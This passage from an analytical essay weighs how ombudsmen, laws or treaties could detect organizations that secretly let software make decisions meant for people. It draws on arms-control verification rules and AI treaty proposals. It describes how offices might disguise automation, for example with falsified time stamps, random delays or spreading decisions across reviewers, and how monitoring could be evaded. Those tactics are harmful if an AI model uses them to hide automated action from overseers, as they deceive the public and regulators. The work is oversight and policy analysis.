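| The AI-written share of letters has jumped from 2% to 40% | 1.2 | 41% |
| A sample of 300 letters contains no accidental traces | 0.9 | 38% |
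| Nobody asks about conflicting dates in test applications | 3 | 65% |

The doubled output raises the probability of automation above 20%, which justifies looking further. The night activity adds little because contractors could explain both it and the doubled output, and the AI wording adds little because AI drafting is common. The ombudsman then sends 240 test applications, half of which contain conflicting dates. This test detects careless reading rather than automation, so the ombudsman assumes that 60% of automated ministries and 20% of human-run ones would fail it.

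If the four signs that point toward automation had likelihood ratios of 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the lack of traces had a ratio of 0.8, the probability of automation would be 26%. With ratios of 8, 2, 1.5, 5 and 1, it would be 93%. The ombudsman should therefore report a probability of about 65%, with a plausible range of 26% to 93%, and say that nobody has measured the ratios. The report should also list the missing evidence, especially how long officials spend on each case and how often they change a draft. The existing evidence is enough to demand an explanation or an inspection, but not to declare a breach.

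Several findings would lower the probability. If officials had asked about the conflicting dates, the probability would have fallen from 38% to 24% instead of rising to 65%. If the ministry now produces a contract for enough temporary reviewers to explain the extra output and the night work, those two signs no longer favor automation, and the probability drops from 65% to about 26%. A strike that stopped all decisions would count against full automation but hardly against nominal approval, which still requires officials to sign.

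An inspection could change the probability more than any of these. Suppose the ministry's logs show that officials spend an average of two seconds on each draft, and that such logs are 20 times as likely under automation. The probability rises from 65% to 97%, and the ombudsman has the internal evidence needed to declare a breach. Suppose instead the logs show that officials rewrite or reject one draft in seven, and that such logs are 20 times as likely when officials decide for themselves. The probability then falls to 9%, and the ombudsman should close the file.

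## Protecting outside monitoring by treaty, as arms control did

If the housing ministry learns that the ombudsman is studying its time stamps and staffing figures, it could falsify both or threaten claimants who share their letters, unless a law or agreement forbids this. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. Their treaties of the 1970s did not allow inspections on each other's territory, so the two countries limited weapons that each could count from outside and promised not to obstruct the counting.

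### What satellites could count

National technical means are the satellites, radars and radio receivers that one state uses to watch another from outside its borders. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that both parties to a treaty would operate this equipment even without the treaty, because it provides basic intelligence. Inspections of weapons sites take place only if a treaty allows them.

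Satellites can count missile silos because silos are large and stay in one place. They can also photograph missile submarines in port and bombers on airfields, while radars and radio receivers can follow test flights. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a closed silo or find a spare missile in a warehouse.

SALT II, which President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, therefore set its main limits on launchers and bombers rather than on stored missiles. Each side could eventually have 2,250 in total, including at most 820 launchers for land-based missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. Nobody outside could see the warheads, so the negotiators agreed to count missiles and launchers by type, according to the history printed with the treaty in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist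 Republics* (2021). Once a country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, and once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too.

These rules could overcount warheads, since a missile tested with several might carry only one. But each side could apply the rules without looking inside a missile.

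The negotiators banned the weapon where even a counting rule would not have helped. The Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, seemed to share many components with the shorter-range SS-20, which SALT II did not limit. The United States asked for a ban on the SS-16 because it would have had great difficulty telling deployments of the two missiles apart.

### The promise not to hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each side's defenses against missiles. Article XII, as printed in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), contains three rules:

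1. Each side uses its own national technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
2. Neither side interferes with the other's national technical means.
3. Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures" that impede this checking, but neither has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

The ban on concealment made hiding itself a violation, so an analyst who saw a new cover go up over a launcher could complain without proving what was under it. The exemption for current practices protected ordinary work, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

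Article XIII set up a commission where the two sides could discuss ambiguous activities and unintended interference. A country that saw something odd could ask about it there before accusing the other of cheating.

These protections lasted only as long as the treaty. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

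### Encrypted tests and look-alike aircraft

During a test flight, a missile sends engineers measurements by radio, which other countries can also record. This *telemetry* can reveal how long the engines burn and how many times the missile maneuvers to release warheads. A country can hide this information by encrypting its telemetry, although others can still detect the flight.

SALT II, published by the State Department as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), lets each side encrypt telemetry unless doing so impedes verification. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the treaty's weakness was that it did not specify which data were needed for verification. The country conducting the test therefore decided what it could encrypt.

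For aircraft, the negotiators used *functionally related observable differences*, which are visible features that indicate whether a plane can perform a particular mission, such as that of a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of a type that also served as a bomber. It agreed to modify them within six months of the treaty taking effect so that satellite images would show that they could not serve as bombers. A painted stripe would not have met this requirement, because a bomber could carry one too.

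SALT II never took effect. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway, but President Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of violating it. In 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions about nuclear forces on SALT limits.

### START's tapes and open roofs

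The START treaty of 1991 closed the gap in the telemetry rule. Article X (text published by the human rights organization Equipo Nizkor) required a country to broadcast all the telemetry from each missile test. The country could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. It also had to hand over recordings and explain how to decode them within 65 days, under the treaty's telemetry protocol (published by the Federation of American Scientists).

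The treaty also allowed some secrecy by letting each side encrypt or encapsulate its measurements on up to 11 flight tests a year. A fixed allowance is easier to check than a general exception for sensitive information, because the other side can count how often a country has used it.

Missiles on trucks and trains were harder to count than missiles in silos because they could move or stay under a roof. START therefore let each side request that the other display its mobile launchers or bombers in the open. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it, so a satellite had at least six hours to take photographs. For truck-mounted missiles, the owner had to open the shelter roofs and move the launchers at least halfway outside. Each side could make seven requests a year.

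Satellite monitoring, even when protected by treaty, was not enough to verify limits on mobile missiles. American satellites could not watch Soviet missile factories continuously, and analysts struggled to distinguish vehicles that carried treaty-limited missiles from those that didn't. START added inspectors at factory gates, a serial number for each mobile missile, and advance notice when missiles moved between sites. The Congressional Research Service concludes that these measures would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to hide some extra missiles, but would have made it harder and riskier.

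### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, repeated START's bans on interference and concealment almost word for word. But it relaxed the telemetry rule, requiring the two sides to exchange data on no more than five launches a year. The information needed to verify a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. New START did not limit the weight a missile could carry, and Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify it.

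New START expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor. Its inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The United States and Russia can still watch each other by satellite, but their promises not to interfere with that monitoring or hide from it ended with the treaty. A separate 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches does not replace those promises, since it does not protect satellites or access to telemetry.

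### The tests that satellites missed

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 show how a government can hide from satellites when no agreement forbids it. In 1995, American satellites had spotted preparations at the Pokhran test site. American diplomats used the evidence to urge India not to test, which also helped Indian engineers understand what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and returned equipment to its usual place by morning. American intelligence agencies gave no warning before the first explosions.

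India had not promised by treaty to leave its preparations visible. Such a promise might have made hiding them riskier, but it would not have helped the satellites see at night. India learned from being caught in 1995, just as organizations can learn from published tests for automation.

### Translating the rules to automation

An agreement between governments, or a domestic law, could apply similar rules to organizations that promise that people will make decisions. The table gives a version of each rule, with its likely benefit and drawback.

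| Arms control rule | Version for automated decisions | What it would reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with satellites | No obstruction of lawful observation or tests | Nothing new, but existing signs would remain available | Staff time spent on test requests |
| No deliberate concealment | No false time stamps, staffing figures or reviewers' names | More trustworthy evidence about timing and staffing | Little for an honest organization; disputes over what counts as disguise |
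| Exchange of data | Published monthly counts of decisions for each reviewer | Reviewers with impossible workloads | Reporting, and some loss of staff privacy |
| Visible differences between aircraft | Different procedures for human and automated decisions | Which channel handled a case | Potentially a great deal of staff time |
| Display of launchers on request | Officials explain randomly chosen decisions at short notice | Whether somebody knows the cases | Interviews, and protection of personal information |

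A non-interference rule would stop an office from forbidding claimants to share their letters, blocking researchers who collect its published rulings, or penalizing people for lawful test requests. The rule would also need a limit on tests, because ten groups running the detail test would take up about 600 hours of staff time. START's yearly limit on displays is a sensible model.

The ban on falsification would be cheap and useful, because it would punish disguise even if nobody could prove what it hid. It might also deter automation itself. With a 10% yearly chance of getting caught, the agency that disguises its automation and keeps 800 caseworkers still saves more than it expects to lose in penalties. If the ban makes caseworkers or suppliers twice as likely to report the deception, the expected penalty rises to $20 million a year, more than the disguise saves.

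Ordinary practices would cause most of the disputes, because from outside they may look the same as deliberate concealment. An office that has always sent its letters at 9 a.m. should be free to continue, just as arms control treaties let a country keep building submarines indoors, but adding random delays to make software look like a person is concealment. The proof of intent will usually be in internal messages.

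#### Counts and visible differences

Published counts of each reviewer's decisions would let anyone apply the capacity test. The public learned that a Cigna doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a month only because reporters saw internal records. A monthly table would have shown the same workload, and an office could identify its reviewers by code rather than by name. A duty to report decisions has a precedent in the European Union, which already requires large platforms to declare how far each content moderation decision was automated.

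The counts would not expose caseworkers who have time to review cases but approve whatever the software proposes. An office could also spread its software's decisions evenly across its reviewers so that none appeared overworked. That would be falsification if some reviewers never saw the cases recorded under their names, but an outsider could not tell from the table.

Visible differences are harder to create for decisions than for aircraft. An office could print "decided by a person" on some letters, but that would be like painting a stripe on a plane. A procedure that software cannot easily complete alone would be closer to the modified tanker. For example, an official could meet the claimant, ask questions, announce a decision and explain it. The official could still read the software's decision from a screen, so even this would be weaker evidence than a plane that cannot carry bombs.

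Mandatory meetings would also be expensive. If the agency held a 30-minute meeting for each of its 20,000 daily cases, it would need 10,000 more working hours a day, or 1,250 full-time employees on top of its original staff of 1,000. Such meetings make sense for serious decisions, such as cutting off someone's income, but not for every routine case.

#### Asking officials to explain their decisions

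Displays on request would take much less work because they involve only a sample. Suppose a monitor chooses ten recent decisions at random, and the office has an hour to put the official responsible for each one on a call. If 10% of all decisions were made without anyone really examining them, one request would have a 35% chance of including none of them. Seven requests a year would include 70 decisions, and the chance of missing every unexamined one would fall below 0.1%.

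This assumes the monitor can recognize an unexamined case. An official who never examined a case could read the file during the hour's notice and give a convincing explanation, while an honest official may have forgotten a case from last month. The monitor should therefore ask about decisions made the same day and give as little notice as possible.

### What AI treaty proposals borrow

Recent proposals for AI agreements also combine outside intelligence with access to what they limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people. The agreement would ban the largest training runs and restrict some research. It would also support the two countries' independent efforts to verify compliance,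 much as Article XII recognized each side's right to use its own satellites.

Coalition governments would use intelligence, supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to look for AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep a collection of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips.

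These rules would do little to reveal hidden automation, which the proposal was not meant to address. People could keep using existing AI, and a server with eight H100s would fall below the limit, though it might be enough to handle the agency's 20,000 daily cases. Even in a monitored facility, an inspector who confirmed that the chips were running a permitted model would not know whether a caseworker read its output.

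*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate AI chips, check that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Arms control negotiators made a similar choice when they added factory inspectors for mobile missiles instead of relying on satellites to find each one.

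The survey describes monitoring inference as less promising, because monitors would have to know about every copy of a model in use. One option is to keep the model in a closely watched data center. That would be feasible for a few powerful models, but an office can download an open-weight model, and it would be hard to recall every copy under any agreement.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Their argument applies at least as well to automated decisions. Nobody has a device that detects when human approval is only nominal, but an inspector with an office's logs can see how long reviewers spend on each draft.

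Baker and colleagues write that a state may be able to use national intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but that it is adversarial and its results may be hard for other countries to check. A government that accuses a rival of automating military decisions may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing an informant or an intercepted network.

### Where missiles and decisions differ

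Missiles are large, few and slow to build. The Soviet Union produced dozens of intercontinental missiles a year in the 1980s, and by about 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven mobile ones a year. The agency, by contrast, could delegate all its decisions without building anything.

An organization can hand decisions to software much faster than a country can expand its missile force. The START negotiators worried about "breakout", the rapid deployment of stored missiles, and limited each side to 250 stored missiles for mobile launchers. An office that already uses software to recommend decisions has a similar reserve, because its managers need only tell caseworkers to approve the recommendations without reading them. A monitor who relies on monthly counts might not learn of the change for weeks.

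Whether this delay matters depends on the decision. American officials in the 1970s considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Finding out after a month may be soon enough to reopen food-benefit cases, but it is too late if two states have agreed that people must approve missile launches.

An organization can also stop delegating decisions to software while an inspection lasts. An office can switch off its software and have people decide the day's cases, whereas no country can dismantle a silo in the 12 hours before a display. The office can do this only if it still has the people, and an agency that has dismissed 800 trained caseworkers cannot replace them overnight.

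Staffing is therefore the closest equivalent of a missile silo, because it changes slowly and leaves records in budgets and payrolls. Like an arms control treaty, an agreement could limit something outsiders can count, for example by allowing each caseworker to decide no more than 25 cases a day. The agency would then need at least 800 caseworkers, which would remove most of the financial reason to automate secretly, though it would not ensure that the caseworkers read the cases.

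Delegation is also a matter of degree, unlike the existence of a silo, because a caseworker may study one recommendation closely and glance at the next. Arms control dealt with some uncertain cases by counting what a weapon could do rather than what it was doing. An agreement on automation could likewise count every decision as automated if software can issue it without a person's approval, even if someone usually checks. But this rule would miss decisions that need a person's signature and get only nominal approval. Covering those would require counting every decision on which software makes a recommendation, including those that people carefully review, and organizations that take review seriously would object with good reason.

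### Using outside signs to direct inspections

If an agreement also provides for inspections, outside monitoring only has to help inspectors choose where to go, not prove a violation. If 100 of 1,000 offices are automated, 50 random inspections would find about five of them. If inspectors instead chose the 50 from the 170 offices with night activity, they would find about 24. Night activity would still be far too weak a sign to justify accusing all 50 offices, since about half of them would not be automated.

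The inspectors should still visit some offices at random. Otherwise they would never inspect the 20 automated offices without night activity, and other offices would soon learn to stop working at night.

Arms control inspections had a similarly limited role. According to the Congressional Research Service, START's 12 types of inspection were meant to confirm what national technical means and data exchanges had already indicated, not to provide independent information. In practice, they also helped each side understand the other's forces and reduced suspicion.

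Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, or presume that a country that refuses has something to hide. The same rule would help with an office that claims its logs are too sensitive to show anyone, although the agreement should offer a confidential way to inspect them before a refusal counts against the office.

Inspectors who arrive weeks after a decision need records that nobody has altered. For autonomous weapons, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep secure records of each attack, which could later show that a person had controlled it. Such records would help because human control may be impossible to see from outside when the same aircraft can fly with or without an operator's decisions.

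An office could protect its records with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The office would publish a hash of each decision's record on the day of the decision, which would reveal nothing about the claimant to the public. When inspectors later asked for the record, they would recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since then. It would not show that the record was originally accurate, since a caseworker could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

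### Privacy and espionage

Letters about benefits can contain medical diagnoses, family disputes and bank details. Even without names, a claimant in a small town may be easy to recognize. Monitors should therefore get counts and times wherever these are enough, and see full letters only with the claimant's permission or in a secure inspection. Counts for each reviewer could also be used to pressure slow but careful employees, which would make cursory review more common. Publishing them only for reviewers with extreme workloads would reduce this risk, but outsiders would then have to trust the office to decide who qualifies.

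The larger objection between rival states is espionage. Time stamps and staffing figures from a defense ministry could show when its staff are on alert or which units are short of people. During the debate over New START, critics worried that the treaty would reveal too little about Russian forces and give Russia too much access to American ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information, and they accept this drawback.

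Arms control treaties kept some information secret. START's ban on concealment did not apply to ordinary cover at missile bases, and neither side could publish the geographic coordinates it received without the other's consent. An agreement on automation could similarly let each ministry withhold a fixed share of its decisions from monitoring. But a ministry allowed to withhold 10% of its decisions could include its automated ones in that share. This risk would be acceptable for routine logistics but not for the decisions that worried the other side most.

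Copying the phrase "national technical means" from arms control treaties could also give governments an excuse for hacking. A satellite can photograph a silo from space, but monitoring the decisions in a ministry's computers could mean breaking into its network, and a government might claim that a ban on interference protected its hackers. An agreement would need to list the permitted methods, such as studying published records, exchanging agreed data and sending test requests, and state that it did not authorize intrusion.

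Rival states also have reason to accept monitoring because each gets to watch the other. A welfare office gains no such benefit from letting researchers examine its letters, so the law would probably have to require it. That makes these rules easier to introduce within a country, where a legislature can impose them and a court can order an office to open its records. Defense ministries would have to agree to them voluntarily, and they make the decisions that a state would least like a rival to see.
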